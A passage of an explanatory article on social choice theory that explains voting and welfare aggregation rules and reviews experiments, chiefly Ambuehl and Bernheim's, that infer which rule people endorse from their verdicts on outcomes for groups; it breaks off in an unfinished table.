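# Inferring an aggregation rule from people's verdicts on aggregated outcomes

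## Rules, profiles and verdicts

An aggregation rule is a function that takes the preferences, or the welfare, of each member of a group and returns one choice or ranking for the group. Every election uses one, and so does every committee that chooses a candidate or a budget. In the late eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began the study of such rules by proposing rival ones that still bear their names. No rule has every property that people want, so some researchers study people's judgments instead. They show people the preferences of a group's members, ask which outcome would be right for that group, and look for the rule that best reproduces the answers.

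This is needed mainly because the familiar rules disagree. For example, suppose a club of 19 members must choose among options A, B and C, and the members rank them as follows.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |
| 6 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | B | A |

Plurality, the rule used in most ordinary elections, picks the option with the most first places. A wins with seven, against six each for B and C, although ten of the 19 members rank A last. Borda's rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Under this rule C wins with 21 points, against 20 for B and 16 for A. Condorcet looked for the option that beats each of the others in a straight majority vote. Here that is B, which beats both A and C by 10 to 9.

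Borda and Condorcet disagree because Condorcet counted the head-to-head contests an option won, while Borda in effect counted the votes it collected across all of them. An option's Borda points equal that vote total. B wins both its contests narrowly and collects 20 votes. C loses to B by a single vote but beats A by 12 to 7, so it collects 21. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through a similar case with 21 voters and four candidates, and lists present-day scholars on both sides of the dispute, which is still open.

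### The rules and their formulas

A *profile* is the list of all members' rankings in one case, P = (R₁, …, Rₙ), where Rᵢ is the ranking of member i. The club's table is a profile with the names removed. An aggregation rule f assigns to each profile P an outcome f(P), which is one option or, if options tie, a set of them. The rule does not have to be sensible, so "always pick the treasurer's favourite" counts as an aggregation rule.

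A *scoring rule* gives points for each rank and picks the option with the most points. If w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_K are the points for the K ranks, and r_k(x) is the number of members who put option x in place k, then

score(x) = w₁·r₁(x) + w₂·r₂(x) + … + w_K·r_K(x).

With three options one can always rescale the points so that a first place earns 1 and a last place 0. A single number is then left to choose, the *middle score* s for a second place:

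score(x) = r₁(x) + s·r₂(x), with s between 0 and 1.

Setting s = 0 gives plurality, and s = 1/2 gives Borda. At s = 1, first and second places count the same, so the option with the fewest last places wins. This rule is called *antiplurality*. When s is above 1/2, moving an option from third to second place in someone's ranking adds more to its score than moving it from second to first. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, interpret a high s as an appreciation of compromise.

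In the club, A scores 7 + 2s, B scores 6 + 8s and C scores 6 + 9s. A wins when s is below 1/7, and C wins when s is above 1/7. B doesn't win for any value of s, so someone who thinks the club should get B cannot be using a scoring rule.

B is the club's *Condorcet winner*. Write v(x, y) for the number of members who rank x above y. Then x is a Condorcet winner if

v(x, y) > v(y, x) for every other option y.

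Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet's criterion is therefore not a complete rule on its own. One way to complete it is Black's method, which uses Borda's rule whenever there is no Condorcet winner.

Rankings don't show how strongly each person prefers one option to another. With numbers for each person's welfare, we can use a different set of rules. Let uᵢ(x) be person i's utility from option x.

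- The *utilitarian sum* picks the x that maximizes Σᵢ uᵢ(x).
- The *Nash product* picks the x that maximizes Πᵢ (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ), where dᵢ is a stated baseline, usually what person i would have if the group reached no agreement.
- The *minimum rule* picks the x that maximizes minᵢ uᵢ(x), the utility of whoever does worst.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) gives all three rules for groups of unequal size. A group's size multiplies its utility in the sum and is the exponent on its utility in the product. The three rules can choose different options as easily as the voting rules can. Suppose three people would gain the following amounts from options X, Y and Z, each measured from a baseline of zero.

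| Option | Gains | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 100, 1 | 201 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Y | 50, 50, 50 | 150 | 125,000 | 50 |
| Z | 40, 60, 90 | 190 | 216,000 | 40 |

The sum favours X, the product Z and the minimum rule Y. All three belong to one family, the *power means*,

M_p = ((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p), for positive utilities.

Lowering p in the power mean gives more weight to the people who have least. At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks options the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them the same way as the Nash product with a baseline of zero. As p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum.

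The sum and the product also need different information. If the third person's gains are expressed in units a tenth the size, her numbers become 10, 500 and 900, and the sum switches from X to Z. The product grows tenfold for every option, so its choice does not change. Anyone who uses the sum must therefore know how one person's units compare with another's. The Nash product does not require this, but it depends on the baseline. If everyone's gains are measured from a point 1,000 units lower, the entries for X become 1,100, 1,100 and 1,001, and the product now favours X too. A single gain of zero also makes the whole product zero, however much the others gain. Moore and colleagues kept every utility in their scenarios at one or higher to avoid such cases.

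### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to settle the matter by writing down what a good rule must do and seeing which rule does it. The economist Kenneth Arrow tried this around 1950, for rules that work from rankings alone, and proved that with three or more options no rule meets five conditions at once. In plain words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, they are these:

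- The rule works for any combination of rankings the members might have.
- Its result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the members rank x against y.

The last condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is the one that most of the familiar voting rules violate. Suppose that two of the six club members who rank the options BCA switch to BAC. No member's preference between B and C has changed, yet the Borda totals become 18 for A, 20 for B and 19 for C, so B wins instead of C. Condorcet objected that Borda's rule let irrelevant comparisons decide the outcome in this way. Majority voting between pairs satisfies independence but violates another condition, since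 it can produce the cycle described above.

The theorem leaves the choice of rule open because it shows that every rule fails at least one condition but doesn't rank the conditions by importance. Those who drop independence still have to choose among the scoring rules by setting s. Others may be able to drop the demand that the rule handle every profile. If the options lie along a line, as tax rates do, and each member likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people never cycles. Using utilities instead of rankings also avoids the theorem and allows rules based on the sum, the product or the minimum. Arrow rejected this approach because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. He described his conditions as "value judgments", and deciding which of them to give up takes a further value judgment.

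### Axioms, procedures and outcomes

People can apply their values to this choice at three points. They can endorse *axioms*, general properties such as Arrow's five, and adopt whichever rule has them. This is attractive because one axiom governs every profile at once. But each of Arrow's conditions looks mild by itself, so a person who agrees to them one by one has agreed to a set that no rule can satisfy. Ambuehl and Bernheim give this as a reason for not asking people about axioms. They add that many axioms are hard for non-specialists to follow, and that some common rules have no known set of axioms that singles them out.

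People can also endorse a *procedure*, by hearing how several voting systems work and saying which they favour. Several experiments have used this method. Ambuehl and Bernheim also recount an informal poll in which 22 voting theorists chose among 18 rules. Approval voting, under which each voter marks every candidate she finds acceptable, came first. But a respondent has to work out for herself what each system would do with profiles she has never seen. This is often hard, and she might, in Ambuehl and Bernheim's words, "reject a seemingly appealing rule after learning what it implies". For example, someone who likes the sound of "most votes wins" may like it less after learning that it gives the club the option that ten of its 19 members rank last. Her answer may also reflect worries about tactical voting, or a feeling about which process treats voters with respect. Those are good reasons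 to prefer one election system to another, but they don't help determine which outcome is best for the group once its members' preferences are known.

The remaining method is to have people judge *outcomes*, case by case. A person sees a profile and says which option the group should get, and nobody mentions a rule. In Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment, participants chose this way on behalf of groups of five. Philosophers have long argued from cases too, but usually from one or two striking ones that the author has picked and judged alone. Moore and colleagues instead generated many cases mechanically and asked members of the public to judge them.

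An advantage of asking people to judge outcomes is that they see what a rule does, at least in the cases shown, before approving it. A person's judgments across twenty profiles may still fit no reasonable rule, just as her favourite axioms may conflict, but a researcher can at least count the judgments that don't fit. Ambuehl and Bernheim warn that a layout which draws attention to the number of first, second and third places could nudge people towards scoring rules, and one built around head-to-head tallies could nudge them towards Condorcet. There is also a philosophical objection that agreement with people's judgments can hardly justify a rule that was fitted to them, which needs a fuller answer than there is room for here.

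### Case votes and verdicts

Case votes and verdicts are easy to confuse. A *case vote* is a person's own response to a dilemma. If a city asks its residents what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail, and one of them answers that it should swerve, her answer is a case vote and goes into the profile with everyone else's. A *verdict* is a judgment of which outcome is right for a group, given the group's profile, such as "given what these people want, the group should get B". Unlike a case vote, a verdict requires knowing what the group's members want.

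A person's own preference can conflict with her verdict about what the group should have. A club member who ranks A first may look at the full table and conclude that the club ought to have C. She has not contradicted herself, because what she prefers and what is fair to 19 people who disagree are different questions.

Case votes alone therefore cannot show which rule people think should combine them, however many votes a researcher gathers. If the club had nineteen thousand members divided in the same proportions, plurality would still select A, Condorcet would select B and Borda would select C. A dilemma with only two possible answers is even less informative, because all three rules then reduce to a simple majority vote.

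Verdicts can partly reflect case votes. A judge who stands to gain from A, or who thinks A the wiser option, may present her own preference as an impartial verdict that A is right for the group. Researchers therefore usually cast the judge as a *planner*, someone who chooses for a group she does not belong to. Ambuehl and Bernheim also designed the planner's choices to leave little room for paternalism, the tendency to discount preferences she disagrees with.

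### The inference problem

The collected verdicts form a list of pairs, (P₁, v₁), …, (Pₘ, vₘ), where P_k is a profile and v_k is the option that someone judged right for it. The task is to find the rule that produced the verdicts. Since people make mistakes, no rule is likely to match every pair. The usual aim is therefore to find the best fit in a set F of candidate rules, which is the rule f with the fewest pairs in which v_k is not among the options in f(P_k). The problem has the same form when the judges see utilities instead of rankings.

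A single pair of profile and verdict can exclude many candidate rules. In one profile that Ambuehl and Bernheim used, two people rank the options ABC and three rank them CAB. C has more first places and is also the Condorcet winner. Under a scoring rule, A earns 2 + 3s and C earns 3, so A wins whenever s is above 1/3, and Borda's rule picks A. A planner who chooses A gives evidence against plurality, Condorcet and every middle score below 1/3. If she chooses C, that is evidence against Borda, but separating plurality from Condorcet takes another profile, such as the club's. A *discriminating case* is one on which the candidate rules choose different outcomes. A profile in which everyone has the same ranking is of little use for telling rules apart, because Condorcet's criterion and every scoring rule with s below 1 pick the shared favourite. Only antiplurality differs, since it ties the favourite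 with the second choice.

The set F has to be fairly small from the start. Even five people and three options produce 42 distinct profiles, ignoring the names of the people and the labels of the options. A rule can assign any of seven sets of winners to each profile, so there are 7⁴², or about 3.1 × 10³⁵, possible rules. Ambuehl and Bernheim calculate that about 3.5 × 10²⁸ of these never pick an option that everyone ranks below another. With so many rules, at least one always matches a given planner's answers exactly, even if it is only a list of those answers. To find out whether a fitted rule is more than such a list, researchers leave some judgments, called *held-out verdicts*, out of the fitting and check whether the rule predicts them. A list of 42 answers would give no prediction for a sixth member or a fourth option.

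## Recovering a voting rule from choices made for a group

Only a few researchers have tried to infer a voting rule from people's verdicts, and Ambuehl and Bernheim have done it in the most detail. They asked 405 Swiss students to choose on behalf of groups of five, and matched each student's choices to the rule that fitted them best. Most students chose as if a second place were worth more than half a first place, so they often favoured a compromise over the option that a majority ranked first. Ambuehl and Bernheim circulated the study in 2021, revised it in December 2024 as *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* and published it in the American Economic Review in May 2026. The detailed figures below come from the 2021 version.

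### The candidate rules and their fingerprints

The search has to start from a short list of candidate rules, since even the 42 distinct profiles for five people and three options allow far too many rules to test. Five people can spread over the six possible rankings in 252 ways, and swapping the labels A, B and C turns each of these into five others that pose the same problem, which leaves 252/6 = 42. Banning any choice that everyone ranks below another option still leaves too many rules, because the ban has no effect in 27 of the 42 profiles.

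Ambuehl and Bernheim took 22 candidate rules from voting theory, of which 15 are scoring rules, four are runoff rules, and three depend on head-to-head contests. The runoff rules drop the option with the lowest score and then hold a majority vote between the other two. Of the three head-to-head rules, Condorcet's criterion lets three of the five people defeat an option, while the other two require four people or all five. These stricter versions often leave several options tied. The rules count as "benevolent" because none ever picks an option that everyone ranks below another.

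A rule's *fingerprint* is the list of options it picks across a fixed set of profiles. Ambuehl and Bernheim used 17 of the 42 profiles and left out those on which nearly all the rules agree. Plurality and antiplurality pick different options on 16 of these 17 profiles, and Borda and Condorcet do so on six. A planner's choices on the same profiles also form a fingerprint, which one can compare with those of the rules.

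Eleven of the profiles measure the middle score s. Suppose four people rank the options CBA and one ranks them ABC. C has four first places and one last place, so it scores 4. B is everyone's second choice, so it scores 5s. A scores only 1. B therefore wins if s is above 0.8. If the split is three to two instead, C scores 3 and B still scores 5s, so B wins if s is above 0.6. A planner who picks C in the four-to-one case and B in the three-to-two case is acting as if s lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

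Another profile narrows the possible values of s. If three people rank the options CBA, one ranks them ABC and one BCA, then C scores 3 + s and B scores 1 + 4s, so B wins when s is above 2/3. Across the eleven profiles, the winner changes at s = 1/3, 1/2, 3/5, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The data can therefore distinguish only 15 scoring rules: one for each of the seven ranges of s that these switching points separate, six that fall on a switching point and produce ties, and the two extremes, plurality and antiplurality.

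### Choosing for five strangers

The planners chose for real workers, whom Ambuehl and Bernheim hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid $15 each to complete one task. The five tasks included labelling 400 images and checking 400 Twitter messages for hate speech. Each option a planner considered was a way of assigning the five tasks to the five workers in a group. A worker who hated transcribing audio would rank an assignment low if it gave him that job.

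The workers first ranked the tasks. They learned that, with a probability of 5%, a computer would pick two tasks at random and give them whichever they had ranked higher, so they had a reason to rank honestly. They did not learn how the experimenters would assign tasks otherwise, so they could not work out how to gain by ranking dishonestly. One planner in four had a real group. Its profile appeared unmarked among the others she saw, so she had to treat every choice as one that might count.

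Ambuehl and Bernheim showed planners abstract symbols in place of the assignments to keep them from second-guessing the workers. A planner could see that a worker preferred the square to the circle, but not which task he would get under either one. She therefore couldn't discount his dislike of filtering hate speech on the ground that someone has to do it. She also had nothing to gain from any of the options.

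The experimenters assigned each planner at random to one of three displays. The first showed each worker as a column of symbols in order of preference. The second was a grid of ranks and options with the workers in its cells, and the third was a grid of workers and options with the ranks in its cells. In all three, planners could rearrange the workers or hide an option, which made it easy to see which of the other two the majority preferred. Borda was more common than rules close to antiplurality under the first and third displays, but less common under the second. The results were otherwise similar across displays.

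Planners had to answer two sets of nine comprehension questions without a mistake before continuing. They made 28 choices about work and 12 about political donations, and after each choice they could name any option they thought just as good. Few of them knew any voting theory. When Ambuehl and Bernheim described Borda's rule to 143 of the students, only 2% could name it.

### What the planners chose

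The table gives four rules' predictions and the planners' choices for six of the 17 profiles. The "High s" column covers scoring rules with s between 4/5 and 1.

| Profile | Condorcet | Plurality | Borda | High s | Planners' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ABC, 3 CAB | C | C | A | A | A 86%, C 13% |
| 1 ABC, 2 BAC, 2 CAB | A | B or C | A | A | A 96%, B 2%, C 1% |
| 1 ABC, 1 ACB, 3 BAC | B | B | A or B | A | A 63%, B 37% |
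| 2 ABC, 3 CBA | C | C | C | B | B 61%, C 38% |
| 1 ABC, 2 ACB, 2 BCA | A | A | A | C | A 72%, C 25%, B 3% |
| 1 ABC, 4 CBA | C | C | C | B | C 70%, B 29% |

In the three-to-two case in the fourth row, 61% of planners chose B, which no worker ranked first or last, even though three of the five workers ranked C first. In the four-to-one case in the last row, only 29% chose B. At least three planners in ten must therefore have switched from B to C as the majority grew from three to four, so their s lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

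The same comparison works for all eleven profiles that measure s. The share of planners who chose as if s were above the switching point was 86% and 96% in the two profiles where that point was 1/3, 63% to 75% at 1/2, 61% at 3/5, 39% to 43% at 2/3, and 25% to 29% at 3/4 and 4/5. The typical planner thus acted as if a second place were worth between 3/5 and 2/3 of a first place. This estimate needs no statistical model, but it assumes that every planner used some scoring rule.

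The first two rows of the table give a rough measure of support for Condorcet. A scoring rule with s below 1/3 rejects A in both profiles, whereas Condorcet's criterion rejects A in the first and selects it in the second. A's share rose from 86% to 96%, so about 10% of planners may have followed Condorcet. Some of them may have made a mistake in one of the two profiles, so a better estimate has to use all 17 choices together.

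### Assigning a rule to each planner

Ambuehl and Bernheim matched planners to rules with a Bayes classifier, a method that calculates how probable each explanation is, given the data. They assumed that in each profile a planner follows her rule R with probability 1 − ε and picks one of the three options at random with probability ε, her error rate. If options tie under her rule, she picks among them at random.

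| Options her rule picks | Chance of choosing each of these | Chance of choosing each other option |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 2ε/3 | ε/3 |
| Two, tied | 1/2 − ε/6 | ε/3 |
| All three, tied | 1/3 | none left |

If c₁, …, c₁₇ are the planner's choices, and errors in different profiles are independent, the probability of the whole list is the product

P(c₁ | R, ε) × P(c₂ | R, ε) × … × P(c₁₇ | R, ε).

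The classifier initially treats all rules and all error rates as equally likely, so it assigns each planner the pair (R, ε) that maximizes this product.

How ties are treated matters because a rule that allows many ties is compatible with almost any answer. Suppose ε is 0.1, one rule picks A, and another leaves A and B tied. If the planner chooses A, the first rule gave that choice a probability of 0.93 and the second only 0.48. If she chooses B, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.48. A rule therefore gets less credit for a correct prediction when it also allowed another answer. Without such a penalty, the rule under which only a unanimous preference defeats an option would fit nearly everyone.

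By this method, 62.5% of the planners used scoring rules with s above 1/2. Borda's rule and rules with s above 4/5 were the two most common types. Fewer than 5% of planners fitted Condorcet, 4.7% fitted one of the runoff rules, and 1% fitted plurality. Ambuehl and Bernheim then reclassified the planners, also using their statements about which options were equally good. The share with s above 1/2 was 61.5%, and plurality's share fell to 0.25%.

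Plurality is the easiest of these rules to apply, so its low share is also evidence that planners were not just saving effort. The University of Zurich's *Choosing for others*, a summary of the published article, contrasts the planners' choices with Swiss elections, where voters can support candidates they like but have only limited ways to vote against those they dislike.

### Could the classifier find a pattern in anything?

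With so many candidates, some rule will match even senseless answers fairly well. Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore simulated 4,000 planners who chose at random and ran them through the same classifier. They also added a "malevolent" version of each of the 22 rules, which reverses everyone's ranking before applying the rule. The classifier assigned a malevolent rule to about half the simulated planners and almost none of the real ones. The average error rate was 0.46 for the simulated planners and 0.10 for the real ones. A rate of 0.10 is equivalent to choosing at random in 1.7 of the 17 profiles. The choices of 42% of the real planners fitted their assigned rule perfectly.

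Even if the listed rules fit well, the list could omit a rule that many people use. To check, Ambuehl and Bernheim used a clustering algorithm to look for groups of planners whose choices resemble each other's more than they resemble any rule on the list. When they allowed one such group, it contained 19 of the 405 planners. Ten groups together contained 12% of planners, and the smallest three had one member each.

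The largest group of planners differed from the high-s rules only in the fifth profile in the table above. In that profile, the high-s rules pick C, which is nobody's first choice and one person's last. These planners picked A, which three of the five people rank first. They may be reluctant to choose an option that someone ranks last when it is nobody's favourite.

The closest earlier study shows why the length of the list matters. In *Does majoritarian approval matter in selecting a social choice rule?* (2005), Ayça Giritligil Kara and Murat Sertel compared Condorcet, Borda and the majoritarian compromise. The majoritarian compromise looks for an option that a majority ranks first, then, if there is none, for one that a majority ranks first or second, and so on down the rankings. According to Ambuehl and Bernheim, the study used four profiles and hypothetical choices between abstract options.

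Three rules are too few to describe what the Swiss planners did. In the three-to-two profile, all three rules pick C, because C is the favourite of a majority and has the highest Borda score. None of them would fit the choice of the 61% of planners who picked B. A researcher who tested only these rules could still find the best-fitting one for each planner, but would miss the most common pattern in the data.

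### Majorities against scores

The low figure for Condorcet could be partly an artefact of the method. Condorcet's criterion picks the same options as scoring rules with a low s on most of the 17 profiles, so a few slips could move one of its followers into another category. The criterion also has nine versions, because two of the profiles have no Condorcet winner and a planner may break each cycle in any way she likes. When Ambuehl and Bernheim added all nine versions to the list, the share of planners who fitted some form of Condorcet rose to 10.6%, although chance would account for part of that increase.

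Profiles with four options give a cleaner test. In one, two people rank the options ABCD, and the other three rank them BACD, BCDA and CDAB. A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by three to two, but B has the better average rank. Both are placed first twice and last once, and B's other two places are both second, while A's are second and third.

| Option | First | Second | Third | Last |
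|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

B has one more second place and one fewer third place than A, and their placings are otherwise equal. Any scoring rule that gives more points for second place than for third therefore ranks B above A, while every Condorcet method chooses A. This profile distinguishes the two families without an estimate of s.

In this profile, 69% of the planners chose B, 21% chose A and 10% chose C. In a second profile built on the same principle, the Condorcet winner again got 21%. Only 11.6% of planners chose the Condorcet winner both times, and more than a third of those said that B was just as good, which suggests they were using plurality or antiplurality. After adjusting for this and for the same planners' other choices, Ambuehl and Bernheim estimate that 6% to 7% of planners actually follow the Condorcet rule. This roughly matches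 the classifier's estimate, and it is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the error model.

### Predicting choices the classifier had not seen

A fitted rule is more useful if it predicts held-out verdicts. For each of the 17 profiles, Ambuehl and Bernheim fitted a rule to each planner's choices on the other 16 and used it to predict the choice left out. A correct prediction of a single option scored 1. If the rule left two or three options tied and the planner chose one of them, the prediction scored 1/2 or 1/3, so that vague predictions had no advantage.

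The fitted rules scored 0.853 on average. Planners who chose at random would score 0.333, but that baseline is too easy to beat, since any sensible rule avoids options that almost everybody dislikes. Giving each planner one of the 22 rules at random produced 0.720, and weighting that random choice by how common each rule was produced 0.762. Because of ties, the highest possible score was 0.921, so the fitted rules achieved 57% of the possible improvement over the 0.762 baseline. Much of the predictive success comes from what planners have in common, but a substantial part depends on knowing the individual.

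Ambuehl and Bernheim also tested the rules on political choices. The planner directed a donation of 30 Swiss francs to one of Switzerland's five largest parties on behalf of five voting-age Swiss residents who had ranked them. Symbols again stood for the parties, so she could not favour her own. Rules fitted to the work choices scored 0.758 on the political ones, compared with 0.653 when the same rules were shuffled among the planners. Rules fitted to the political choices scored 0.812 on the work ones.

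The results differed between the two settings. The political part used only seven of the three-option profiles, on which plurality and Condorcet cannot be told apart. When Ambuehl and Bernheim reclassified the work choices from the same seven profiles, the share of planners with s above 1/2 was 13.6 percentage points lower for politics than for work. The shares for Borda's rule and for the group containing plurality and Condorcet were both higher for politics. So people seem to have a fairly stable inclination towards compromise, but its strength varies with what the group is deciding.

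Students in Zurich are an unusual sample, and 70% of those in the study placed themselves on the political left. Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore ran a shorter version with 805 American and 712 Swedish adults, weighting the answers to resemble each country's population. In this version, the planners chose which of four well-known charities should receive $20, or 170 Swedish kronor. Only 8.0% of the Americans and 5.8% of the Swedes chose the Condorcet winner in both of the four-option profiles designed to test for it. The overall distribution of rules hardly differed between the two countries, although their welfare policies differ greatly. Seven profiles are too few to estimate the share of each rule precisely, so the similarity between the countries is a more reliable finding than any single percentage.

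Ambuehl and four other colleagues also gave an abridged version to elected members of Germany's federal and state parliaments. Ambuehl and Bernheim report similar results there, with higher values of s among members of more centrist parties.

It is less clear how far these choices reflect people's views about real politics. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked the Americans and Swedes to compare two imaginary candidates, one whom most citizens either love or hate, and one who is nobody's favourite but whom most could accept. About 80% said that the second better represented the will of the citizens. Those with a higher s were slightly more likely to say so, but the relationship was only marginally significant. All the planners also chose for groups of five, where each last-place ranking came from one visible person. The experiments don't show whether people would give the same weight to last-place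 rankings from a fifth of a large electorate.

### Ranks and strength of feeling

A planner might value second places highly because she thinks it important in itself that nobody gets his last choice, or because she uses ranks as clues to how strongly people feel and wants to minimize total disappointment. Borda had the second reason in mind. He argued that if a voter ranks the options ABC and we know nothing else, we have no reason to place B nearer to A than to C, so B should get a score halfway between theirs.

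Ambuehl and Bernheim looked for such guesses by removing options. They used a consistency condition called Amartya Sen's α, which says that someone who chooses A from A, B and C should still choose A if C becomes unavailable. In one test, one worker ranked the options ABC, one ranked them ACB and three ranked them BAC. Almost no planner wanted C, so removing it should have made little difference.

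| What the planner saw | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| All three options available | 63% | 37% |
| C unavailable, but still shown in the rankings | 57% | 43% |
| C missing from the rankings as well | 1% | 99% |

Most planners chose A when the rankings showed C, and the small change in the second row is within the range of chance. When the rankings left C out, nearly all of them chose B, which three of the five workers preferred. The likely reason is the worker who ranked the options ACB. The other four all put C last, so C looks like a bad option, and a worker who ranks B even lower must dislike B strongly. Without C, the rankings show only that he is one of two workers who prefer A to B.

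Two other tests gave similar results. In the four-option profile described above, almost no planners chose D. Making D unavailable while leaving it in the rankings barely changed the share who chose A, the Condorcet winner, which went from 21% to 22%. Deleting D from the rankings raised that share to 62%. In the other test, making the third option unavailable but still visible had more effect, lowering the leading option's share from 75% to 64%. Deleting the third option altogether lowered that share to 1%.

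These reversals violate Sen's α and show that planners' choices depend on options that the group cannot have. They do not prove that planners estimate strength of feeling, because a planner who simply gives each second place 0.7 of a point would also choose A when C is visible and B when it is not. To separate the two explanations, Ambuehl and Bernheim asked the planners how strong they thought people's preferences were. For the work tasks, planners guessed the lowest wage that an average worker would accept for the task he ranked first, second or third. For the donations, they guessed how much an average citizen would pay to bring about or prevent a gift to each party he ranked.

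These guesses imply a middle score. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the money values that a planner attaches to a first, second and third choice, then a planner who wanted to maximize their total would use

s̃ = (u₂ − u₃)/(u₁ − u₃).

For example, someone who thinks that citizens value their first choice at 10 francs, their second at 6 and their third at nothing should use a middle score of 0.6. On average, planners whose s̃ was 0.1 higher used an s that was only about 0.017 higher. The relationship was statistically significant for the donations but not for the work tasks. Guesses about other people's wages are noisy, which would make a real connection look weaker than it is.

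Guesses about intensity cannot explain all of the attachment to compromise. A planner's s for work predicted her s for politics well, but her s̃ in one setting did not predict her s̃ in the other. If s came only from guesses about intensity, it should have varied between the settings as those guesses did. In their 2024 revision, Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore conclude that people care about ranks both for their own sake and as evidence of how much is at stake for each person.

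A planner may not have one fixed rule. If she sets s partly by guessing how much people mind getting their second choice, new information about their feelings could change her verdict even if every ranking stayed the same. The rule fitted to her choices describes how she chooses when she knows only people's rankings.

### Honest rankings

The planners could also assume that the rankings they saw were sincere. Voters in an election lack the workers' incentive to be honest, and a rule that rewards compromise gives them opportunities to gain by lying. In the club of 19 members described earlier, Borda's rule picks C with 21 points against 20 for B. Four members rank the options ABC. If two of them report BAC instead, B gains two points and beats C, their last choice, by 22 to 21. Borda knew of the problem and is said to have replied that he intended his rule for honest men.

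In the 2024 revision, Ambuehl and Bernheim report that the principles that make manipulation difficult lead to outcomes that people find unappealing. A designer who wants to reproduce the planners' verdicts must therefore either find another way to learn what the members of a group really prefer or accept a rule whose outcomes the planners would like less.

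## Recovering a welfare function from judgments of gains and losses

The planners in Zurich saw only rankings, so they had to guess how much a second place was worth to a worker. A researcher can remove that guess by stating what each person stands to gain. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares an option that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The utilitarian sum is the same for both options, but the Nash product is higher for the first. A single vote from each person cannot show which option has the higher product, because votes do not record intensity. Researchers can test the sum, the product and the minimum rule directly by collecting verdicts on stated gains.

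### Dividing grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. Both men cared about the fruit only for its fictional vitamin F. Jones's body got 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's got 50 milligrams from each piece of either fruit. The question came at the end of the applicants' entrance examination, and they had five minutes to mark the most just of five divisions.

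Smith should clearly get the avocados, which are useless to Jones. The grapefruit are harder to divide, because each one gives Jones 100 milligrams but Smith only 50. Giving Jones all 12 makes the sum largest, while giving him eight makes the minimum largest and leaves each man with 800 milligrams. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose the equal amounts and 2% chose the largest sum.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave other groups of respondents the same numbers with different stories. In the "tastes" version, Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit, and Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either fruit. In the "beliefs" version, the numbers described how much vitamin each man thought the fruit contained, and nobody knew the true amounts.

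| Jones gets | Smith gets | Value to Jones, Smith | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
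| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Answers to the needs and tastes versions differed more when Smith got less from the fruit. When his benefit per fruit was cut from 50 to 20, the two men could benefit equally, at 400 each, only if Jones's share fell to four grapefruit. In the needs version, 82% of respondents still chose equality, although Jones would have benefited five times as much as Smith from each grapefruit Smith received. In the tastes version, only 6% chose equality, and 47% gave Jones every grapefruit. People apparently think that a group should compensate someone for a poor metabolism but not for a weak liking for fruit.

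Even for needs, support for equality fell to 38% when Smith's body extracted only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so that equality left Jones with two grapefruit. Another 27% gave Jones six grapefruit and Smith the rest. The minimum rule therefore predicts these verdicts well only when helping the worse-off person doesn't require too large a sacrifice from the other.

Needs and tastes might call for different welfare functions, each of which verdicts could identify. Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested this with a second needs problem that offered the same possible pairs of benefits as the first. Grapefruit now contained only vitamin F and avocados only vitamin G. Jones needed F, but also some G to absorb it, and Smith needed only G. Support for 800 each fell from 82% to 37%, and 38% of the 110 respondents chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. The questionnaire mistakenly omitted the division worth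 900 and 750, but only 8% had chosen it in the original problem, so its absence cannot explain the change. A more likely reason is that the division worth 1,200 and 600 gives each man six avocados, and avocados are the only fruit that both men need.

Any rule that depends only on utilities must give the same answer to both problems. A welfare function fitted to verdicts about one kind of good may not predict verdicts about another, even when the stated benefits are identical.

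### Choosing the best compromise

Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote a few problems by hand, whereas Moore and colleagues generated theirs by computer and selected cases where the proposal with the largest sum of gains differs from the one with the largest product. Participants imagined advising a health department on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". The stated gains were fewer days waiting for an appointment, fewer minutes travelling to one, dollars off the cost of a visit, or extra years of life.

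In one scenario, the first proposal cuts the average cost of a visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the others. The second cuts it by $51 for every group. The third is worse than both under either rule.

| Savings | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
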